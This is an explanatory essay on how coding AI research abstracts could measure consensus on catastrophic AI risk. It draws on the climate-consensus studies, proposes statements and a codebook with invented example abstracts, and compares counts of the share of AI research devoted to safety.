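# What coding AI research papers for their positions on catastrophic risk would find

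## How coding abstracts produces a consensus figure

Researchers can gauge how far a scientific field agrees on a claim by surveying its members or by counting the published papers on each side. Researchers doing large counts usually read only the abstracts. In abstract coding, readers assign each abstract to a category, such as endorsing the claim, rejecting it or taking no position, and the totals serve as a measure of consensus. The best-known result comes from climate science, where 97% of papers that take a position endorse the view that humans are causing global warming.

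Some AI researchers believe that AI could cause a global disaster, possibly human extinction. Others think this is unlikely, or a distraction from harms already under way. How well a count of AI papers would show where the field stands depends on how the papers are counted. The people who produced the 97% figure for climate made several choices about method, and other reasonable choices give very different numbers.

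### Two counts of climate papers

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, published an early count in 2004 and expanded on it in a later book chapter, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. She searched the Web of Science, a database of refereed journals, for the phrase "global climate change" and sorted 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 into six groups. About half dealt with the impacts of climate change, roughly 15% with methods and slightly under 10% with the climate of the distant past. About 20% explicitly endorsed the claim that the climate is changing at least partly because of human activities, and another 5% proposed ways to limit the change. She placed no papers in the sixth group, which was for those refuting the claim.

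The 2004 essay originally gave its search phrase as "climate change". Seven weeks later, Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) restored the missing word "global". The next large count showed that this one word changes the sample a great deal.

The 97% figure comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), which Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues produced as a volunteer project of Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science. They searched the Web of Science for articles from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and found 12,465. They then removed papers that were not peer-reviewed, were not about climate or had no abstract, which left 11,944. A search for the broader term "climate change" over the same years would have returned 43,548.

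Two raters then read each abstract independently. They saw the title and the abstract and nothing else: no author names, no journal, no date. Twenty-four volunteers took part, though twelve of them did more than 97% of the work. Each rater recorded what kind of research the paper reported and where it fell on a graded scale of endorsement. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*, a reply to a critic, gave the final count at each level:

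| Level | What the abstract does | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | States that humans are causing warming, without saying how much | 922 |
| 3 | Implies that humans are causing warming | 2,910 |
| 4a | Does not address the cause | 7,930 |
| 4b | States that the human role is uncertain | 40 (estimate) |
| 5 | Implies that the human role is minimal | 54 |
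| 6 | Rejects or plays down the human role, without a figure | 15 |
| 7 | States that humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

Three quarters of the endorsements are at level 3, where the rater infers a paper's position from what its abstract takes for granted. A typical abstract says that carbon storage in soil is important for mitigating global climate change but never mentions the cause of warming. The rater counts it as an endorsement because the remark would make little sense otherwise.

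The two raters at first disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. They could then compare their reasons anonymously and change their ratings, which reduced the disagreement to 16%, and a third person settled the rest. Studies that code AI papers also face disagreement between raters. The original scale put "uncertain" abstracts in level 4 along with those that took no position, so the team re-read a random 1,000 level 4 abstracts and scaled up the number of uncertain ones they found. The resulting estimate of 40 across level 4 is rough because it corresponds to only about five abstracts in the sample.

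### From the counts to 97%

Of all 11,944 abstracts, 66.4% took no position, 32.6% endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. None of these numbers is anywhere near 97%. To get there, let E be the number of endorsing papers, R the number rejecting and U the number that are explicitly uncertain. The endorsement rate is

E / (E + R + U) = 3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%

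The formula leaves out the 7,930 abstracts without a position, so the 97% describes about a third of the sample. Cook and colleagues insisted on this restriction when both critics and supporters quoted the figure as if it covered the whole literature. Papers that neither endorse nor reject the claim, nor express uncertainty about it, are called no-position papers, or silent papers for short.

Excluding abstracts that state no position is a choice. Counting them as failures to endorse the consensus would give 32.6% from the same ratings, while counting only rejections against it would give 99.3%. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, preferred to count only rejections. They drew 3,000 abstracts at random from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012, set aside 282 that were not about climate science, and found four sceptical ones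 among the other 2,718, which gave them 99.85%. When they excluded abstracts with no position, as the 2013 study did, they got 99.53%. The two results are close only because rejections are so rare. Fewer than a third of the 2,718 abstracts endorsed the claim, so in a field with a substantial number of dissenting papers, the treatment of abstracts with no position could decide the result.

The rule for implicit endorsement matters about as much. Oreskes assumed that papers on impacts and on mitigation accept that humans are changing the climate, and so counted 75% of her abstracts as endorsing the consensus. Cook and colleagues applied their own criteria to 894 abstracts from the same period and search phrase, nearly the same set, and found that 28% endorsed the consensus and 72% took no position. Their figure was lower because they had a stricter rule about what an abstract may imply.

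The economist Richard Tol argued in a published re-analysis, *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, that the 2013 study's sample was unrepresentative and full of irrelevant papers, that its data were of low quality, and that incomplete disclosure made key results impossible to reproduce. He also corrected for rating errors and arrived at a consensus of 91%. Cook and colleagues have the stronger argument about that correction. Tol assumed that errors followed the same pattern at every level of the rating scale. This turned 293 abstracts that took no position into rejections, none of which he identified. When raters resolved their disagreements over such abstracts, 98% of the changes went to endorsement and 2% to rejection. Correcting with those proportions changes the figure from 97.1% to 97.2%.

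Tol's complaint about the sample has more merit. Lynas and colleagues searched for "climate change" without requiring "global", and the narrower search phrases used in 2013 would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found. But they found few such papers, and Tol himself accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

### What the authors said about their own papers

A paper may well take a position that its abstract omits, so in a second phase Cook and colleagues emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers on the same scale, based on the full text. Only 14% replied, but they rated 2,142 papers.

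The share of papers rated as taking no position fell from 66.4% to 35.5%. Some of that drop might reflect which authors chose to answer, so it is fairer to compare the two sets of ratings for only the 2,142 papers whose authors did. The volunteers had found no position, or uncertainty, in 62.5% of those papers' abstracts, so most of the drop remains. Authors classed 53.8% of the papers whose abstracts took no position as endorsing.

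Rejections went up too, from 12 papers by the raters' reading to 39 by the authors' own. In proportion that is a bigger rise than the one for endorsements, which went from 791 to 1,342, although in absolute terms the silence had hidden far more agreement than dissent. The overall rate came out at 1,342 endorsing papers against 39 rejecting ones, or 97.2%. (Authors who placed a paper exactly at the midpoint of the scale dropped out of this calculation, so it has no separate term for uncertainty.)

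This second phase is arguably the most valuable part of the study because it provides some direct evidence about the two thirds of papers whose abstracts state no position. Without it, a critic could say that those papers might support any position at all. The evidence is limited by the low response rate, and authors were describing a paper, which may not reflect everything they privately believe.

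### When such a figure is informative

The endorsement rate is easy to compute for any topic, but it may not reveal anything about the field. Climate science has several easily overlooked advantages that make the rate more informative.

The papers first have to bear on a shared factual claim. The climate counts concern the cause of warming that instruments have already recorded. Oreskes distinguished this from the speed and manner of future change, on which climate scientists still disagreed, and agreement about the present does not imply agreement about forecasts. Even a claim about the present needs exact wording. If the claim is that humans cause most of the warming, only levels 1 and 7 of the scale count, and Skeptical Science reported that 65 of 75 such abstracts, or 87%, endorsed it. (The counts in the table, 64 and 9, give nearly the same share.) Among papers that authors rated themselves,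 228 of 237, or 96%, endorsed this stricter claim. Changing the claim can therefore lower an abstract count by ten percentage points even if nobody's opinion changes.

There also has to be a literature that studies the claim. Some climate papers test how much of the warming comes from greenhouse gases and how much from the sun or natural fluctuation, and their results could support or contradict the claim. Oreskes consulted journals because a published result has had to satisfy expert colleagues that the evidence supports it. But the formula gives the same weight to a paper that tests the claim and one that repeats it in passing. If nearly all the endorsing papers only repeated the claim, the rate would measure what authors find natural to write in an opening sentence.

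A lopsided count also means little if only one answer can be published. The climate literature is partly reassuring on this point. In addition to taking a random sample, Lynas and colleagues used an algorithm to rank all 88,125 papers by words typical of sceptical abstracts, then read the top 1,000 and found 28 sceptical papers. Dissenting work evidently does pass review sometimes, but a count of published papers can't show how much is rejected or never written. Cook and colleagues raised a milder worry, that scientists write cautiously and raters may therefore see "no position" where the author has one.

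Finally, readers can interpret the figure only if they know why some abstracts take no position. Oreskes's explanation was that experts do not restate what they all accept, and the self-ratings gave that some support. In another field, authors might leave a claim out because they have never considered it or think it lies outside their subject. The same formula would still discard their papers and produce a percentage that looks just as clear.

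### The missing count for AI

No study seems to have taken AI papers through the whole procedure, from a keyword search to an endorsement rate for a claim about catastrophic risk. The closest is probably *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), whose coding instructions are to record whether a paper endorses, contests, qualifies, or merely describes each risk or mitigation it discusses. The instructions also rule out codes as broad as "AI risk". This is sensible for comparing papers' concerns, but it means the results can't be converted into a single figure like the 97%, which requires every paper to be coded against the same claim.

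Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes a global disaster, up to and including human extinction. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that involves extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The distinction affects what a coder looks for, since a paper on AI-assisted pandemics may treat catastrophe as a serious risk without addressing extinction.

Technical papers were slow to discuss existential risk from AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of possible research directions, says in its preface that its writers knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed the subject at length. The preface attributes this to historical factors. Oreskes read the silence of climate papers as a sign that the matter was too well settled to need stating, but the preface does not suggest this about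 AI.

A capabilities paper aims to make AI systems perform better or to apply them to some task, and does not set out to study their risks. An AI safety paper is harder to define, and in practice the term covers whatever a given study classifies as safety research. One study may include work on making image classifiers robust to noise, while another may count only work on keeping advanced systems under human control, so any count of safety papers has to be read with the definition used.

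## Choosing the statement that papers are coded against

The climate raters coded papers against a single claim, but researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent for AI. They disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, how probable one is, and how much effort to spend on preventing it, and a paper can support a claim about one of these while opposing a claim about another. The study's designers therefore have to choose a statement before coding begins, and that choice alone can change the endorsement rate from 100% to zero.

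### Four candidate statements

Here are four candidates, roughly in order of strength:

| Short name | Statement |
|---|---|
| Possibility | AI could in principle cause a catastrophe. |
| Worth working on | An AI catastrophe is probable enough to deserve work on preventing it. |
| Likelihood | An AI catastrophe is likely unless people adopt new safeguards. |
| Priority | Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe should be a global priority. |

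The possibility statement is very hard to deny. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, Yampolskiy (2021) points out that somebody could build a dangerous AI on purpose and argues that nothing could be done to stop them. An author who rejects the statement would have to claim that even a deliberate attempt to build such an AI must fail.

The priority statement is adapted from one that many well-known AI scientists signed in May 2023. The original calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, quotes it.

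Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely must also think it is possible, so the likelihood statement is stronger than the possibility statement. The priority statement doesn't fit this order, because it neither implies the likelihood statement nor follows from it. One author could want governments to treat a 5% risk as a global priority. Another could think catastrophe is likely but see no point in prioritizing it because they believe it can't be prevented.

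Survey answers show how much the wording matters. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of people who work on language processing, included a version of the possibility statement: that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. A statement about priorities won more support, with 58% agreeing that understanding artificial general intelligence, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for their field. Some of them may have been thinking of the benefits, however. The survey is older than ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of current opinion.

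### An observed cause and a future probability

The climate claim is about warming that has already happened, so an author who says that humans caused 5% of it clearly rejects the consensus, but an author who gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't clearly reject anything.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is a real example. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he multiplies six conditional probabilities:

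65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

The result is his estimate of the chance that, by 2070, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit his premises. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable. He calls the risk "disturbingly substantive" and says that what to do about it is a separate question.

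A coder would record that Carlsmith explicitly endorses the possibility statement. He probably endorses the worth-working-on statement by implication, since he says the issue seems serious. He takes no position on the priority statement. His 5% estimate is doubtful evidence that he rejects the likelihood statement, even if "likely" means more than an even chance. The estimate is a forecast of what will happen given whatever safeguards people adopt, whereas the likelihood statement is about a world without new safeguards, for which he could consistently give a much higher number.

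The probability of a catastrophe can depend heavily on whether organisations and governments act to reduce the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous reasoning in between. The 272 experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. The panel gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as they were, but only five if pragmatic mitigations were in place. When an abstract gives a probability, it may be unclear which of these scenarios it assumes.

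If an author's probability of catastrophe is p, the possibility statement requires only p > 0 and the likelihood statement requires p > 0.5. The threshold for the worth-working-on statement usually falls in between and depends on how bad the author thinks the catastrophe would be and what the work would cost. Two authors who both say 1% could therefore disagree about whether the risk is worth working on. Carlsmith's 5% isn't unusual. It was also the median answer when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

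### What counts as a catastrophe

All four statements contain the word "catastrophe", which writers on AI risk use loosely. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both worried researchers and their critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They proposed keeping "existential" for human extinction, but noted that philosophers also use it for a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the wider meaning. It treats survival, the capacities of civilisation and people's meaningful agency separately, because humanity could survive and still lose most of its future potential. A paper that predicts permanent subjection to AI is therefore about existential risk only under the wider definition.

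Saeri and colleagues use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Their experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of global democratic collapse. The costliest hurricanes have done more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that small changes to them could move some risks across the 10% line. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above that line even with mitigations. Another was inequality and unemployment. Under this definition, an economist who forecasts large losses from automation could endorse the possibility statement without mentioning anything most readers would call a catastrophe.

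Some taxonomies are broader still. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, follow the European Union's AI Act in looking for large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Their 13 categories include loss of control and warfare, but also discrimination and environmental damage. A coder who treated "systemic" as a synonym for "catastrophic" would count much of the research on algorithmic fairness as research on catastrophic risk.

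The codebook therefore needs its own threshold. In the worked example below, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths that AI contributes to, in any way and over any length of time.

### A codebook and four invented abstracts

The six codes here follow the climate scale but drop its distinctions about how much of the warming humans cause. The example sentences are invented and apply to the possibility statement.

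| Code | When a coder uses it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | The text asserts the statement | "AI could cause a global disaster." |
| Implicit endorsement | The text would make little sense if the statement were false | "We design an emergency plan for disasters caused by AI that kill millions." |
| No position | The text neither addresses the statement nor relies on it | "We make image recognition faster on phones." |
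| Uncertain | The text addresses the statement and leaves it open | "It is unclear whether AI could ever cause a global disaster." |
| Implicit rejection | The text takes for granted that the statement is false | "We trace how the myth of deadly AI spread through the press." |
| Explicit rejection | The text denies the statement | "No AI system could cause a global disaster." |

Any probability expresses some uncertainty, so coders need a narrow rule for the "uncertain" code. An author who puts the risk somewhere between 1% and 80% is uncertain about the likelihood statement but endorses the possibility statement.

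The following four abstracts are also invented:

- Reward modelling: "Advanced AI systems that pursue the wrong goals could lead to catastrophic outcomes for humanity. Reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a system's behaviour, can help to specify the right ones. We present a reward model that agrees with human raters more often than earlier models do."
- Jailbreak defence: "Users can trick language models into giving harmful answers, from tips on fraud to instructions for biological weapons. We present a filter that blocks most of these tricks and rarely interferes with ordinary requests."
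- Ethics: "Talk of human extinction distracts governments from harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring and the surveillance of workers. We examine recent policy documents and argue that governments should spend their attention and money on these harms instead."
- New architecture: "We introduce a neural network design that processes long documents with less memory. It matches the accuracy of larger models on standard tests at half the cost."

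A strict coder might record them like this:

| Invented abstract | Possibility | Worth working on | Likelihood | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Explicit endorsement | Implicit endorsement | No position | No position |
| Jailbreak defence | Implicit endorsement | No position | No position | No position |
| Ethics | No position | Implicit rejection | No position | Explicit rejection |
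| New architecture | No position | No position | No position | No position |
| **Endorsement rate** | **2 of 2 (100%)** | **1 of 2 (50%)** | **None to count** | **0 of 1 (0%)** |

The four made-up abstracts show that the rate can take almost any value even if no author's views change. They are not evidence about actual AI research.

Several of these codes are debatable. The reward-modelling abstract implicitly endorses the worth-working-on statement because it gives the danger as the reason for the work, but a coder can't tell whether its first line expresses a conviction or follows a convention of the field. The jailbreak abstract is a borderline endorsement even of the possibility statement, because a biological attack might kill only a few people. It takes no position on the worth-working-on statement, because blocking fraud would be enough reason to build the filter. Oreskes assumed that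 climate papers about mitigating a problem accept that the problem is real. If coders made the same assumption here, the jailbreak abstract would also count as an endorsement, and the rate would rise from 50% to 67%.

*Solving the Right Problem*, an ongoing review by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, covers theories about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It excludes papers on mitigation that assume such a theory without developing it. That makes sense for a catalogue of arguments, but a study of what authors accept has reason to include them, because even an assumption in an opening line is weak evidence of acceptance.

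The codebook should also rule out coding the architecture paper as an implicit rejection on the grounds that nobody would advance a technology they thought catastrophic. The designers may never have considered the risk, or they may be worried about it but believe that somebody else would build the same thing.

### Misuse, loss of control and gradual harm

A person might use AI to build a weapon, or people might lose control of an AI system that then causes harm itself. One survey question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covered both routes by asking about extinction or similar disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", while another asked only about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Limiting the possibility statement to loss of control would change the jailbreak abstract's code to "no position", and limiting it to misuse would do the same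 to the reward-modelling abstract.

Coding the route separately seems better than building it into the statement, but coders will not always be able to tell which route a paper means. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) sorted risks from 74 frameworks by whether a human or an AI caused them, and put 21% in an "other" category because the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between the two. Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem classifying an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon, because it plausibly belonged under both weapons and dangerous AI capabilities. A count of AI papers should therefore let coders record more than one route, or none.

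Gradual catastrophes are harder to code because they involve subjects that researchers with no interest in extinction also routinely study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an existing distinction between decisive existential risks, which come about through a single overwhelming event, and accumulative ones, which build up over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment, the concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among the accumulative risks.

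Suppose the invented ethics abstract also said: "Left alone, these harms could bring about the collapse of democracy worldwide." With a threshold of a million deaths, its codes might stay the same. With the thresholds that Saeri and colleagues used, it would explicitly endorse the possibility statement, and arguably the priority statement too, since it argues that governments should concentrate on harms that could end in catastrophe. The coder would then have counted a critic of extinction talk as a supporter of global action on catastrophic risk. That is a defensible reading of the abstract, but it would be misleading in a headline figure, which most people would take to be about extinction.

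A sensible rule would include both sudden and gradual catastrophes, but the paper itself would have to link its topic to catastrophe. A paper on biased hiring shouldn't count as an endorsement merely because the coder can imagine the bias leading to one.

### Disputing a priority without denying a risk

The unaltered ethics abstract contains nothing about whether AI could cause extinction. Its authors might think the danger is imaginary, or real but less urgent than the harms they study. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yampolskiy quotes, calls the first response denial and the second deflection. People who deflect accept that the problem is real but argue against trying to solve it, perhaps because other things matter more.

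Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument behind such papers. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment in AI increase, technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies steer discussion towards future risks, and politicians write laws for future systems. The second premise is that, if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Together the premises imply that it does distract from those harms. Neither premise mentions the probability of extinction, so somebody who put that at 50% could accept the whole argument. Swoboda and colleagues think the premises are mostly unsupported, but a coder has to record an author's position whether or not it is well supported.

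Many people hold both objections. Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said in a 2024 interview that the idea of AI destroying humanity was very unlikely and speculative, and that focusing on it drew attention away from more important things. If she wrote this in an abstract, a coder would record explicit rejections of the likelihood and priority statements, but also an implicit endorsement of the possibility statement, because "very unlikely" implies that the event is possible. A count based on the possibility statement alone could therefore include prominent sceptics in the consensus.

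A single scale from "worried" to "sceptical" would not work, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both. The sample was small and only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so these percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general.

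Objections about probability and objections about priorities can be hard to separate within a single sentence. Field, following Yampolskiy's taxonomy, classified "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" as an objection about priorities, but it could equally be a claim about probability. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% accepted, combines a forecast with a judgement about what to do now. Coders should record whether a paper disputes the probability, the priority or both, and use a separate code for papers that leave this unclear.

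### How strong the statement should be

The main argument for a weak statement is that it gives a larger sample and requires less guessing from coders. Abstracts are short, and many more of them will say that AI could be catastrophic than will say how likely this is. A weak statement would also make the comparison with climate research fairer, since most of the endorsing abstracts there only implied that humans were causing some of the warming.

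But agreement with a weak statement may mean very little. Suppose every author in one field puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, every author in another puts it at 60%, and they all state this in their papers. Both fields would then endorse the possibility statement at a rate of 100%. For the likelihood statement, leaving aside the condition about safeguards, the rates would be zero and 100%. Only the likelihood statement would reveal the disagreement between the fields, which matters a great deal for policy.

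If only one statement can be used, the worth-working-on statement looks like the best compromise, because serious researchers disagree about it and an abstract can endorse it without giving a number. Its weakness is that it combines a probability with a judgement about how to spend effort. It would be better to code each abstract against all four statements and record any stated probability, time horizon and definition of catastrophe. This takes little extra time, as the coder is already reading the abstract.

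Abstracts may not be enough, though, for coding papers against the stronger statements. Skeptical Science reported that raters in the climate study found the most explicit form of endorsement in only 18 abstracts, or 0.8%, and weaker forms in 36%. Authors who rated their own full papers put about 10% in the most explicit category. If AI papers are similar, a count that used the likelihood statement would require coders to read whole papers or authors to rate their own.

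## Choosing the papers: how much AI research is about safety

The next decision is which papers to code. Oreskes searched a database for a phrase about the climate and coded the results, as did Cook and colleagues. Researchers studying AI papers could do the same with a phrase such as "existential risk", or they could take a census, which means collecting and sorting every paper that a field published in certain places and years. The papers they collect, by either method, are the study's corpus.

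A census also measures the share of AI research that is about safety. Estimates of that share range from less than 1% to more than 8%, mostly because they cover different years and venues and use different definitions.

### Searching for risk terms

A search phrase can favour one side. Lynas and colleagues found that searching with the phrases from the 2013 climate study would have missed most of the sceptical papers in their own sample. The problem is probably worse for AI, because people who worry about catastrophe use their own terms, such as "existential risk" and "loss of control", while critics may write about "hype".

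Suppose, purely for illustration, that 300 papers endorse a statement about catastrophic risk and 100 reject it, so the true endorsement rate is 75%. If a search phrase appears in 80% of the endorsing abstracts but only 40% of the rejecting ones, the search returns 240 endorsements and 40 rejections:

240 / (240 + 40) = 86%

With a phrase that critics prefer, found in 40% of the endorsing abstracts and 80% of the rejecting ones, the same literature gives a much lower figure:

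120 / (120 + 80) = 60%

The search would also miss most of the silent papers. That doesn't change the rate, because the formula excludes them, but it means nobody can report how many there were.

Search terms also bring in papers on unrelated subjects. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) points out that "alignment" can refer to lining up images as well as to giving AI the right values. In *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) adjusted their queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They gave up on some topics, such as verifying that systems behave correctly, because they found no query that worked well enough. The 90% figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers in their corpus than any other journal, though one might not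 expect to find views on human extinction there.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used keywords only to find candidate clusters, which are groups of papers linked by citations. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI, and found 42. After reading titles and a sample of abstracts, they kept eight, with 15,197 papers on robustness, on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and on ways for AI systems to learn what people want. All AI-focused clusters together held over 1.9 million papers, so Toner and Acharya suggested that safety might be less than 1% of AI research, an estimate now mainly of historical interest.

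Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risks and the future of AI, and judged about 41% of it relevant to safety. Its most-cited works include *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines much smarter than people. They left this cluster out of their total because it wasn't mainly technical, but its 500 or so relevant papers would probably be the most useful in the collection for a study of positions on catastrophic risk.

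### What a census leaves out

A census doesn't require search terms, but researchers still have to choose which sources to cover. Two recent censuses cover the main programmes of leading AI conferences and leave out workshop papers, journals, preprints and company reports. Silva also excluded the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some tests of dangerous AI capabilities may well appear.

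These omissions matter because a lot of writing about catastrophic risk never reaches a conference. Juric and colleagues noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments. They added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the long-term dangers of AI, had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. A conference census misses some of the most worried researchers. It also misses critics who make their case in books and newspapers, so it isn't clear whether adding all this material would raise or lower the endorsement rate.

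Publication databases cover more papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which works with researchers at Georgetown University, uses one that combines many sources. But according to ETO's *Documentation*, its figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to obtain. They also omit research that companies and armed forces don't publish. Toner and Acharya tried Chinese translations of their keywords and found no further clusters. This informal check is mild evidence that little technical work is being missed, but it reveals little about what Chinese authors write on catastrophe.

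### The broad count

Of the recent counts, ETO's uses the broadest definition. It covers research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world conditions, with minimal harmful side effects. That includes explainability, undesired bias and robustness to noisy data as well as alignment with human intentions. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology refined the definition by labelling articles by hand. The team then wrote rules, many based on keywords, that predicted those labels with at least 74% precision. They used the rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on that set. ETO describes the resulting numbers as estimates.

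ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017–2022, or 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018–2023, again about 2%. Safety research grew by 312% from 2018 to 2023, but the rest of AI research grew too.

A newer edition covers 2019–2024. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with at least one American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine as roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles. Safety articles would then be nearly 3% of AI research. ETO does not report this share, which is a rough calculation from rounded figures.

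The apparent rise from 2% to 3% isn't good evidence of a trend. The American share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions, although their periods overlap heavily. Actual authorship can't have changed that quickly, so changes in the underlying data must explain much of the drop. ETO says it has made its information on authors' affiliations more accurate, and other revisions may have affected the totals.

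ETO's broad definition covers much technical work that has nothing to do with catastrophe, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas, polls of researchers and most public policy research. *ARCHES*, the survey of research directions that openly discusses human extinction, might not qualify. ETO also says it would not count an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments, because the effect is too indirect. A corpus of 45,000 articles chosen by this definition would therefore leave out many papers that take a position on catastrophic risk.

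### The conference counts

A 2026 census covered all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of those accepted) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

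Silva used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025. The venues were the same three conferences, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. One language model screened every paper, keeping doubtful cases. Another read the 8,374 that remained and dropped those that treated safety or ethics as a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers, 3.1% of the total. The annual share of safety papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

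Silva deliberately defines safety narrowly, as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Discrimination goes in the ethics class. Leading AI companies use much the same boundaries in their own safety frameworks, and Silva adopted them to show what they exclude, above all harm to Black people, which Silva argues is itself catastrophic. Someone who accepted that argument would define safety research differently.

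| Count | Years | Definition of safety | Safety papers | All papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, earlier edition | 2017–2022 | Broad | About 30,000 | English-language AI articles | 2% |
| ETO, later edition | 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 | English-language AI articles | About 2% |
| ETO, newest edition | 2019–2024 | Broad | About 56,000 (inferred) | About 2 million (inferred) | Nearly 3% (inferred) |
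| Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |
| Silva, ten venues | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 | 69,290 | 3.1% |

### Why the figures differ

The gap between the two conference counts comes almost entirely from their dates. When limited to 2020–2025, the three-conference census has 1,320 safety papers out of 41,114, or 3.2%, compared with Silva's 3.1%. The counts are not independent, however, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate. The three conferences supply 59% of Silva's papers, and both projects used DeepSeek language models with nearly the same four classes, so any mistake built into that approach would affect both.

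ETO's lower figure, 2%, is harder to interpret because it covers years before the sharpest rise in safety's share of research. Between 2023 and 2024, that share went from 1.5% to about 4% in both conference counts. Across the years up to 2023, it was only 0.9% in both, less than half of ETO's figure. ETO's figure therefore doesn't show that leading conferences pay more attention to safety than the rest of AI research does.

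The conference share looks so low in those years because ETO and Silva define safety differently. ETO counts work on biased AI systems, which Silva classes as ethics. Ethics papers made up between 5% and 7% of Silva's corpus every year, and about 40% of them were on fairness, so counting fairness research alone would add at least two percentage points. The conference share for 2020–2023 would then be around 3%, without any of the research on robustness and explanation that ETO also counts. With similar definitions, leading conferences seem to publish proportionally more safety work than AI research as a whole. That would not be surprising, since the wider field includes a great deal of applied work in areas such as medicine.

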